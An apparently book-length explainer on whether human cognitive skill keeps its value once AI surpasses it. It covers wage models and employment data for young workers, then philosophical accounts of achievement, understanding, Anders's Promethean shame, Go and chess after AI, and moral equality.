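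Wages could change abruptly during the transition to this economy. If computing power limits automation, wages change smoothly and workers move gradually from one task to another. If computing is plentiful and know-how is the limit, machines take over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages jump up or down. When machines take over the last task a skill was useful for, the wage for that skill immediately falls to the cost of the computing that replaces it.

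The market value of human skill depends heavily on whether machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh break work into small tasks of differing complexity. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do and machines reach it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but drops his assumption that all types of work cost about the same to automate. Moving around and handling objects come easily to people but can take a great deal of computing, while mathematics takes relatively little. If essential physical work is expensive enough to automate, people may keep doing it for a long time and earn a real share of income, which would favor plumbers over mathematicians.

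Restrepo's title comes from his remark that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the economy he describes nobody would notice much. People in that economy still wouldn't be practically obsolete, because each hour of their work would free some computing for another use. They would be economically obsolete if that computing were worth less than their food and rent.

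### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had reduced and then ended the need for horses on farms, and he expected machines to do something similar to human labour. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Comparative advantage applied to horses too. There must have been some job at which a horse was closer to matching a tractor than it was at others. Horses were still replaced, because their work no longer covered the cost of their oats and stable. They are therefore a fair counterexample to the claim that gains from trade guarantee a living.

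The comparison with horses is weaker as a forecast for people. Unlike horses, many people own houses, pensions and shares, so some of the income from machines will reach them, though how much depends on who owns the machines. People can also vote to tax those owners. They are customers too, so firms could lose sales by replacing them, whereas tractor makers lost no customers when the horses went. This may not protect people much, because those without an income can't buy much, and firms could go on producing for those who own the machines.

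Property and votes protect people's incomes, but they don't raise the price of anyone's skill. A woman who lives on dividends from a robot manufacturer is much better off than a retired carthorse, but her labour may be worth no more in the market than the horse's.

People can also move into work that didn't exist before. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. New work tends to pay well because few people have the expertise yet. But if a machine can learn a new job as fast as a person can, this advantage may last only as long as it takes to train for the job.

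### The part of the job that remains

A machine that does most of a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose a surveyor charges $1,000 for a report on a house. She spends nine hours measuring and drafting, and one hour deciding whether a crack in the back wall matters. Then a machine does the measuring and drafting for $50. If reports now sell for $350, she earns $300 for an hour of judgement, three times her old hourly rate, because every report still needs that hour.

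Whether there will be work for all the surveyors depends on how many more reports customers buy. A report takes a tenth of the human time it used to, so customers would have to buy ten times as many to keep every surveyor busy. If they buy only three times as many, the work will take 70% fewer hours, and competition for those hours will push the $300 down unless few surveyors can judge cracks well. The premium disappears if a machine learns to judge cracks too.

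*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses this mechanism to answer Restrepo. When machines can produce almost anything, people still have to decide what to aim for, check the output and take on the liability, so human checking becomes the bottleneck and people "will indeed be missed". In OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, mathematicians have to read the results that lack a Lean proof, but a computer has already checked the logic of the rest. The reply to Restrepo therefore holds only if checking stays hard for machines, and he assumes that no work will stay hard for them.

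The market value of human skill also depends on which part of a job the machine takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with two groups of clerks who both lost routine tasks to computers.

| US workers | Number, 1980 | Number, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
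| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Routine bookkeeping was the easy part of an accounting clerk's job. Once it was automated, the job consisted more of problem-solving, which fewer people could do, so pay rose and the number of clerks fell. An inventory clerk's routine work included the most expert tasks, such as working out prices and checking stock against specifications. After those were automated, the job was mostly counting and stacking, which more people could do, so the number of clerks rose and pay fell.

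Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new. They treated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field. When occupations lost their less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and the number of workers tended to fall. The opposite tended to happen when they lost expert tasks. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets used to set them apart. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

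Systems that prove theorems and write software seem to be taking over expert tasks. If the same pattern holds, work in those fields will pay less and be open to more people, which would help newcomers and hurt anyone who spent ten years acquiring the expertise. But the pattern depends on people still doing the remaining tasks, and it comes from a period when computers could take over only work that programmers had spelled out in rules. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted once it became cheap.

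### Paying for a person

Some customers want a person to do the work. A couple may want a human to conduct their wedding, even if a machine would speak better. No amount of computing can replace a person in such work, so $\alpha$ would be infinite and Restrepo's first assumption would fail. If people always spent 5% of their income on services that only a person could provide, and the money went to the providers, labour's share could not fall below 5%. In an economy twenty times the size of today's, that share would equal today's entire output.

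Restrepo doubts that the preference is so firm. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the best therapists, was available at any hour and never got tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". The medical example is convincing because parents want the child to recover, but it is weaker evidence about weddings and other services where a human being is part of what the customer pays for.

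Cognitive skill can keep a market price even when a machine surpasses it. Spectators still pay to watch the best human chess players, although a program on a phone plays better, because they want to see a contest between people. The players' skill matters relative to that of other people. But such contests support only a few winners, and most people who play chess well have never made a living from it. In most of the services that people might prefer to buy from a person, such as company or hospitality, they aren't paying mainly for cleverness.

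### What has happened to employment so far

These mechanisms can all operate at once, so only evidence can show which is strongest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence. It uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could speed up or do.

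Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

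The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and doesn't appear in the same way where people mostly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job, and most of what a 22-year-old knows comes from textbooks. Base pay has hardly changed. If machines already capped these wages, one might expect pay to fall towards the machine's cost. Perhaps wages are slow to adjust, or perhaps employers who can use a machine leave the post empty.

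The size of the gap is uncertain. Young workers' employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. This adjustment may remove a false cause, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education, but it may also remove part of the real effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large national government survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating how much of the gap AI caused.

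Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect on jobs in the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment did not spike in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

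Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a hotel job isn't counted in the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed either. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The household survey is also much smaller, so it could miss a modest change.

Results from other countries are just as mixed. Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026) describes a study he carried out with colleagues, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found in November 2026 that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by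 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But total employment over the same period grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) presents the German findings alongside an analysis of all 27 EU countries by Eurofound, an EU research agency, which found no disproportionate effect on the young. The share of newly hired young people who entered occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

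The Canadian figures show the opposite pattern from the American ones. The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis published on 14 October also found no clear link between AI and employment in the United States.

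Economists also disagree about what else could have caused the American gap. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) lists two possible causes besides AI. Remote work makes it harder to train and supervise beginners, and today's graduates lost some of their schooling and social life to the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu found some support for the remote-work explanation, a link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and how much remote work an occupation offers. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. Allowing for exposure to higher interest rates made almost no difference.

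The timing casts doubt on AI as the cause of rising graduate unemployment. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates' advantage in employment had been shrinking since the 2010s, and that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023. EPI's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to do work exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but that young workers' relative position had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It then kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal would not explain.

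NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms, in which the companies that invested most in AI increased entry-level employment by 12% in the two years after adopting it. The economist Anders Humlum cites the study as evidence that heavy users of AI are hiring more than anyone else. This seems to contradict the idea that AI replaces beginners, but a fast-growing firm has reasons both to hire beginners and to buy new software, so AI may have caused little of the hiring.

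## Achievement, understanding and the shame of being outdone

A beginner who bakes her own bread could usually buy a better loaf, and a cheaper one too if she counted her time. Nobody would pay her to bake. If a skill were worth only what the market pays for it, she would be wasting her Sundays, and so would most people who sing in choirs. The argument for that conclusion is short:

1. A skill is valuable only for what it produces.
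2. If a machine supplies the same product better and more cheaply, nobody gains anything by producing it with the skill.
3. So a skill loses its value once a machine can supply its product better and more cheaply.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is nearly true of a cheap, reliable machine, though machines can break down and their owners can raise prices. The first premise is easy to miss because people who argue this way seldom state it. It holds for some skills, such as long multiplication. We can test whether it holds for all skills by looking for one whose product was always worthless.

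### Unnecessary obstacles

Golfers spend decades learning to hit a ball into a hole, even though nobody needs it to be there, and they would turn down an offer to have someone carry it. The philosopher Bernard Suits had such cases in mind when he defined playing a game, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Thomas Hurka sets out the definition of a game in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the players accept those rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a harvester is not playing a game, since he would use one if he could.

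Hurka thinks good games are worth playing because they are difficult. Rock, paper, scissors has rules that get in the player's way, but it isn't hard, and he doubts that playing it has much value. To show what difficulty adds, he gives each goal a person reaches one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are worth 7 units. Suppose instead that one main goal depends on two intermediate goals, each of which depends on two smaller ones. The four smallest goals are worth 1 unit each, the two intermediate ones 3 each, and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Hurka calls the model artificial, but it explains why a long, connected plan is a greater achievement than a series of unrelated tasks. Such a plan is also harder, because more steps can go wrong.

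He adds a second source of value. If difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is good too, and most golfers have some of that love. A professional who plays only for the money gets the good of difficulty without the good of loving it.

Defending the first premise by saying that golf's valuable product is enjoyment implies that a pill that gave more enjoyment for less money would make golf pointless. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates the brain so that people seem to be climbing Everest or curing cancer. Hurka thinks life on it would be lacking because its users never actually reach any goal. Some people would plug themselves in, and others may refuse only because the idea is strange, so the example makes the first premise doubtful but doesn't refute it.

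In the other half of the paper, John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, a bad player who loves the game has most of what it offers, and it matters even less that a machine plays better. *Games and the Good Life* criticizes both men's definitions of play but defends the view that games have value apart from their uses.

### The climber and the mathematician

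In 2005 the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest. Climbers went on walking up. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains why a helicopter passenger hasn't achieved what they have. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product can be worthless, as standing on a summit is. The passenger gets the same product as the climber, but without the difficulty or the competence. (Delsalle's landing was presumably an achievement in flying.)

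Difficulty depends on the person. Bradford notes that tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. Achievement also requires competence, which someone lacks if he stumbles on success while hopelessly confused about what he is doing. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin. She thinks achievement is good because exercising our characteristic capacities is good, and achievement exercises reason through competence and the will through difficulty.

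By this definition, washing clothes on a washboard is an achievement. Bradford accepts this, and says we don't take it up because we have more valuable things to achieve. Hurka's model explains this better because he is willing to deny significant value to achievements that repeat the same kind of step. That would explain why carpentry is a popular hobby and scrubbing is not.

The emphasis on effort causes another problem. A poet's best lines may come to her without struggle. Her will does little, so it seems Bradford should credit her with less achievement than a poet who labored over the same poem. Most readers would probably disagree. If what we admire is an ability working near its limit, a machine that removes drudgery may leave the achievement intact.

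A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture may know that a machine could give her the proof this afternoon. If she asks for it, she gets the proof without the achievement of finding it. If she finds it herself, the work is as hard for her as it would have been in 1950, and the proof is just as much her own.

But her case differs from the climber's in two ways. First, the summit was never worth anything, but the theorem may have been. Before such machines existed, her proof would have given other people something they lacked, and now it may only duplicate what they have. Second, climbers agree that helicopters don't count, while mathematicians have always been free to use the quickest honest route, including other people's theorems. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, warn that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Golf shows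 that arbitrary obstacles can be worth having, but it helps when many people accept the same ones, as they already do in mathematical olympiads but not in research.

### When the employer brings in the machine

The mathematician can choose whether to ask for the proof, but employees often have no such choice. Danaher and Nyholm judge the size of an achievement by four things: the value of the output, how far it resulted from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort and training it took, and how freely the person did it. They argue that automation weakens the first three, and they call the resulting loss an "achievement gap".

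The gap is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job, but it is more interesting when people keep their jobs and work alongside the machine. A warehouse worker who follows a route from an algorithm may walk as far as before but no longer plans anything. Danaher and Nyholm compare a technician who maintains the robots in a car factory to a member of a musician's road crew. The gap can affect even designers. The people who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't work out its winning moves and were sometimes surprised by them.

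The comparison with a road crew is a little unfair to technicians, because tracing an intermittent fault through a dozen tests is the sort of connected plan that scores well in Hurka's model. Danaher and Nyholm consider the reply that many great achievements are collective, but they doubt it will console someone who now has only a marginal role in the team.

The fact that some jobs now offer less achievement also does not show that workers as a whole have fewer chances of it. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply that shares the general worry about meaningful work, argues that the claim rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Autor and Thompson's accounting and inventory clerks suggest that automation can either increase or reduce the chances of achievement, since only the inventory clerks lost their most expert tasks. Danaher and Nyholm do not count the gains and losses.

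Danaher and Nyholm suggest four remedies. Employers could strengthen other sources of meaning, such as autonomy and companionship. They could also keep some human work in the product, for instance by letting workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture. People could take more pride in what their team does, or they could look for achievement outside paid work. Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge that the first remedy will seem empty if the job is stapling paper. The last may be the most promising, but people need free time and an income to pursue it, and machines may be better at their hobbies too.

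### Play and being needed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a book about a world where machines are better than people at everything. *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), a review of the book, explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. Under *shallow redundancy*, machines do virtually all paid work, but people can still do useful things for themselves, such as exercising or learning a language. Under *deep redundancy*, even these efforts are pointless, because tiny robots could condition your muscles while you sleep and brain editing could give you the language without study. Bostrom calls this the "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort.

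Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is the easier problem, and that a culture that taught people to use leisure well could largely solve it. Deep redundancy worries him more. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. One of his answers is "artificial purpose", or challenges that AI would design for us. Games suit this role well because people want to take part themselves, and having a machine run a marathon for them wouldn't satisfy that.

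Many people will feel that this leaves out the good that work does for others. A nurse on a night shift knows that her patients would be worse off if she went home, but nobody depends on a chess player in this way. Hurka agrees. He compares winning a chess tournament with an equally difficult political struggle that frees a nation, and he thinks the struggle is better as an activity as well as in its result. If people could cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through a doctor's procedures as a game, but they would not be saving anyone. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that deep utopia would lack a crucial ingredient by this standard.

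Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. Hammerton objects that this shows only that some plausible theory of meaning allows a meaningful life in utopia. Bostrom doesn't defend the theory against its rivals or say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. His reply also seems unlikely to satisfy the nurse, who could appreciate good things before her shift and still wanted to be of use.

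A better reply is that being needed depends on someone else being badly off. The nurse is needed because people are ill, and we would think her wicked if she hid the button to stay needed. Hurka draws a similar lesson from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noted that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no such pain. Something good would be lost, but no decent person would preserve the disease to keep it.

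Some needs also depend on who meets them. A boy who wants his grandmother to watch the school play won't accept someone else in her place, even someone who knows more about theatre. As long as people care about one another in this way, deep redundancy can't be complete. This does little to show that cognitive skill is valuable, though, because the boy wants his grandmother there whether or not she is clever.

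According to The Independent, Bostrom goes further and considers a future in which even leisure is redundant because brain implants can supply the satisfaction directly. These implants resemble Nozick's experience machine, and anyone who thinks it matters whether we really climb the mountain has the same reason to refuse both.

### Having a proof and grasping why it holds

Add up the odd numbers in order and the totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, always a perfect square. There is a quick proof. If the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, the next one is $2n + 1$, and

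$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$$

so the pattern holds at the next step too, and hence for ever. A student can check every line of this and still wonder why squares come into it. Then somebody draws a square of dots and adds an L-shaped border along two sides. The border has $2n + 1$ dots, and the result is the next square. Many people feel that only now do they see why.

A machine can supply either argument, but the student has to understand it herself, just as she would have to listen to a concert herself. The argument about cheaper products therefore applies less to understanding a proof than to the proof itself, which she can get elsewhere.

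Understanding is distinct from achievement. Some philosophers treat knowledge as an achievement, but Bradford objects that this definition would be circular, because achieving anything already requires knowing what one is doing. Understanding can also come easily. The picture of the dots takes seconds to grasp, and Bostrom's brain editing would take no effort. A mathematician can still gain understanding from reading a machine's proof, even though she has lost the chance to find it first.

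Hurka explains the value of understanding with the same model he uses for achievement. Knowing seven isolated facts, such as the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches, is worth 7 units, while knowing seven truths of which the general ones explain the particular ones is worth 17. Correct but unexplained theorems would rank near the bottom of this scale, even if they were very useful.

Mathematicians had this argument long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the proof arose because people wanted one they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

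Recent responses are more varied. In the spring of 2025, about thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems that an OpenAI model could not solve. Scientific American reported that they discussed a future in which they would pose questions and guide machines, much as a professor guides graduate students. Later that year Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, described using a model to settle a step in his own research. He thought mathematicians might have entered a brief but enjoyable period in which AI speeds up their work but cannot yet do it without them.

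Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, wrote in December 2025 that current systems were reaching "artificial general cleverness", an ability to solve wide classes of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc methods. He distinguished this from genuine general intelligence and compared its effect to a conjuring trick that becomes less impressive once you learn how it works. That reaction may be partly a matter of taste, since plenty of good human proofs also look less magical once explained. But Tao is famous for his own cleverness, so it is striking that he concedes cleverness might exist without the rest of intelligence.

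In February 2026 eleven researchers, among them Martin Hairer and Lauren Williams, published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own work, to test whether AI could answer them without expert help. They stressed that finding a proof is only the last and best-defined stage of research, after finding the right question and a framework for thinking about it. If OpenAI's unreleased model did pose some of its own problems, the earlier stages may not remain human work either.

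The practical threat to understanding is probably the quantity of machine mathematics. Someone has to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts before anyone can say what we can learn from them. Machines may help by writing better explanations, but even a clear explanation takes time to absorb, so people will have to choose which truths they want to understand.

### Anders on Promethean shame

Someone can accept that her skill keeps its value and still feel small beside a machine. The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders called this feeling *Promethean shame*, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind, in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). A full English translation of the volume appeared only in December 2025 (Progressive Geographies, *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, 2025).

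Günther Anders's account of human shame before machines starts with a 1942 diary entry about visiting a museum of technology in California with a companion. When one of the complicated machines started up, the man lowered his eyes and put his hands behind his back. Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* quotes the passage, in which Anders says it was as if the man were ashamed of bringing such "heavy, graceless, and obsolete instruments" into the machines' company.

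Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes the feeling of being outdone by machines as shame at the embarrassingly high quality of things that man himself has made. Anders traced this shame to what he called the Promethean gap. People's power to make things has grown while their other faculties have stayed much as they were. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists the gaps Anders had in mind as those between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the device and the human body. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb, because people could build it but could not imagine or mourn what it would do.

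Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, describes three stages in Anders' argument. People first lose control of the means of production, then become ashamed of not being things, and finally feel inferior to machines and degrade themselves before them. Anders thought people envied manufactured goods partly because these are replaceable. A burnt-out light bulb can be replaced with an identical one, but a person who wears out can't be. Fuchs sees the same wish to be replaceable in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope that people will one day move their minds into computers.

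Anders described this shame but did not endorse it. He thought that people who felt it had deserted to the machines' side. His companion's hands were less precise than a lathe, but they could button a child's coat, which a lathe can't do. Their imprecision is a reason for shame only if hands ought to be as precise as lathes.

It is harder to say how common the feeling is. Anders argued from scenes he interpreted himself, and Fuchs notes that he used exaggeration as a method. The man in the museum may have been bored or cold rather than ashamed. Pollman says that Anders also drew on his own experience of work in exile, including the assembly line, where a worker who can't keep up finds himself "inept" and without a place. That experience sounds real, but such a worker may be afraid of the foreman and of losing his job, which is different from feeling shame before a machine.

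Dawsey, a sympathetic reader who writes for a socialist magazine, makes a related criticism. He thinks Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does, and so overlooks the conflict between workers and owners. Someone chose the assembly line's speed, and did so for a reason. It's also hard to see who could do anything about the trouble if it lies in how humans are made. Fuchs answers part of this criticism by arguing that Anders saw technology and society as shaping each other. Dawsey's point about the assembly line still holds, because a slower line would relieve the worker's distress without making his hands more precise.

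### Chess and Go after the machines

Lee Sedol may be the clearest recent case of what Anders described. He had won 18 world titles at Go when AlphaGo beat him four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, and Danaher and Nyholm report that he saw no point in going on because even as the best human player he would not be at the top. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game.

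On Suits's account, Lee's game had not changed, since he had the same rules and the same human opponents. But Lee seems to have wanted both to overcome obstacles and to play Go as well as anyone or anything could, which he could no longer do once a program played better. So a skilled player can care about the product after all. Lee's case is complicated, though, because he had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, had talked of retiring before he met AlphaGo, and kept competing for more than three years after the match.

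Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In December 2022 the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. Many of those accounts must be idle, and many were opened because of the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so the figure can't show that machines made chess more popular. It does show that people kept playing. The effect of machines on Go is harder to judge, because the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo.

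There is better evidence about how well people play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a program far stronger than any person to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the human decision. The quality of decisions changed little for decades, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

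Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have freed players from traditional strategies. The study compares time periods, so it can't rule out other causes, but the timing is persuasive because professionals began learning from the programs soon after they became available. The study used a Go program to judge play, so a player who memorised a program's opening would score well whether or not she knew why it worked. Some of the improvement could therefore have come without understanding.

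Both games survive partly because organisers keep machines out. A phone can now beat any grandmaster, so cheating is easy and tournaments have to search players for devices. Suits's definition explains why organisers do this, since a player who secretly takes her moves from a program breaks the rules that made the contest worth entering.

Employers have no such rule. A firm that wants accurate accounts is unlikely to forbid the best way of producing them just to keep the work satisfying for its accountants. The history of chess therefore suggests that a cognitive skill can stay worth having after machines surpass people at it, and that people can even get better at it, but not that anyone will be paid for it.

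Life-saving work is even less like a game, because the person put at risk by the obstacle hasn't agreed to it. Suppose a machine halves the number of deaths in some operation, and a surgeon insists on operating herself because she loves the difficulty. Her skill is as admirable as a climber's, but a climber mainly risks her own life. Patient safety may require surgeons to stay in practice in case the machine fails, but a surgeon who wants the pleasure of doing something hard can get it on a simulator.

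## Does a person's worth depend on intelligence?

Lee Sedol mattered just as much after he lost to AlphaGo as he had before. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is hard to explain. Most people think that killing a person is worse than killing a mouse, and when asked why, they tend to say that a person can reason, make plans and understand that she has a future. By that reasoning, anything with a better mind than a person's might matter more than a person does.

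*Moral status* is the standing that makes a being matter for its own sake and gives it claims on others. A mouse has some, since it is wrong to torture one for fun, and a stone has none. *Basic equality* is the view that all persons have the same moral status, whatever their abilities. The argument against it runs like this:

1. A being's moral status rests on its cognitive capacity.
2. Cognitive capacity comes in degrees, and some people have more of it than others.
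3. If status rests on something that comes in degrees, whoever has more of it has higher status.
4. So cleverer people have higher moral status than less clever people.
5. So a machine cleverer than everyone would have higher moral status than everyone.

Cognitive capacity almost certainly comes in degrees, but ranking people by it requires a single scale. One person may be brilliant at algebra, and another much better at noticing when a friend is upset. We can't rank one above the other until we agree how to weigh these abilities. This difficulty doesn't arise with a machine that is better than us at everything, because it would rank first under any weighting.

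Most people reject the conclusion. In 1809 Thomas Jefferson, though he owned slaves himself, wrote to the French abolitionist Henri Grégoire that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people's persons or property. But philosophers disagree about which premise is false.

### Aristotle's natural slave

The classic attempt to base people's rank on their ability to reason is in the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle claimed that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, such a person can follow someone else's reasoning but can't deliberate, so he can't work out for himself how to live. Aristotle concluded that a master should think for both himself and the slave, much as the soul rules the body, and that both would benefit.

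The evidence contradicted Aristotle. Slaves in Athens kept accounts, taught children and managed workshops, all of which require deliberation. Pasion started as a slave in an Athenian bank, later ran it and became a citizen. Aristotle conceded that some slaves were free men who had been captured in war. He also remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, which suggests that slavery served the master's needs more than the slave's.

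Even if some people really could not plan their lives, it would follow only that they needed help. A woman who can't manage her money may need a guardian to spend it for her, but he would be stealing if he spent it on himself. Aristotle can't conclude that she exists for the guardian's use just because the guardian reasons better, unless he also assumes that lesser minds exist for the sake of greater ones. He believed something like this about nature, since he thought that plants exist for animals and animals for people, but few people now share that belief. Without it, even a machine far wiser than we are would at most be suited to act as our guardian.

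The use of Aristotle's theory also shows how easily people misjudge who lacks reason when they benefit from the answer. In a debate at Valladolid in 1550, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used the theory to defend the conquest of the peoples of the Americas, and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas argued against him.

### Points inside a circle

The best-known defence of equality attacks the step from degrees of capacity to degrees of status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls asks us to think of the points inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, a point with coordinates $x$ and $y$ lies inside it when

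$$x^2 + y^2 < 1$$

For the point (0.1, 0.2) the sum of the squared coordinates is 0.05, and for (0.6, 0.7) it is 0.85. The first point is near the centre and the second is near the edge, but both are equally inside the circle. Rawls calls being inside the circle a *range property*, which everything within the range has equally even though the underlying quantity varies.

Rawls thinks the range property that matters for justice is moral personality. A person has it if she can form a view of what is good for her and can understand and act on a sense of justice, at least to some minimum degree. Someone with a keener sense of justice may make a better judge, but she isn't more entitled to just treatment. If Rawls is right, a machine with both abilities would be our equal regardless of its intelligence, but a theorem-prover with neither would not.

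Richard Arneson doubts that any such line can be justified. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999), he asks why it should matter whether someone falls within the range but not where. If we scored rational capacity from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 20, a person who scored 21 would have the same moral status as one who scored 95, but a far higher status than one who scored 19. It seems odd for reason to matter so much at the line and not at all above it. A voting age also draws a sharp line, but legislators chose it for convenience and could have chosen another, whereas moral status is not supposed to depend on convenience.

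Some abilities, however, work like Rawls's circle. You have to understand what promising is to make a promise, but understanding it more deeply doesn't make your promises more binding. Once two people can make demands on each other and answer for what they do, greater intelligence doesn't obviously change what they owe each other. This gives a reason to draw the line at these abilities, though the line will still be blurred, and it may be unclear which side a toddler or someone with advancing dementia falls on.

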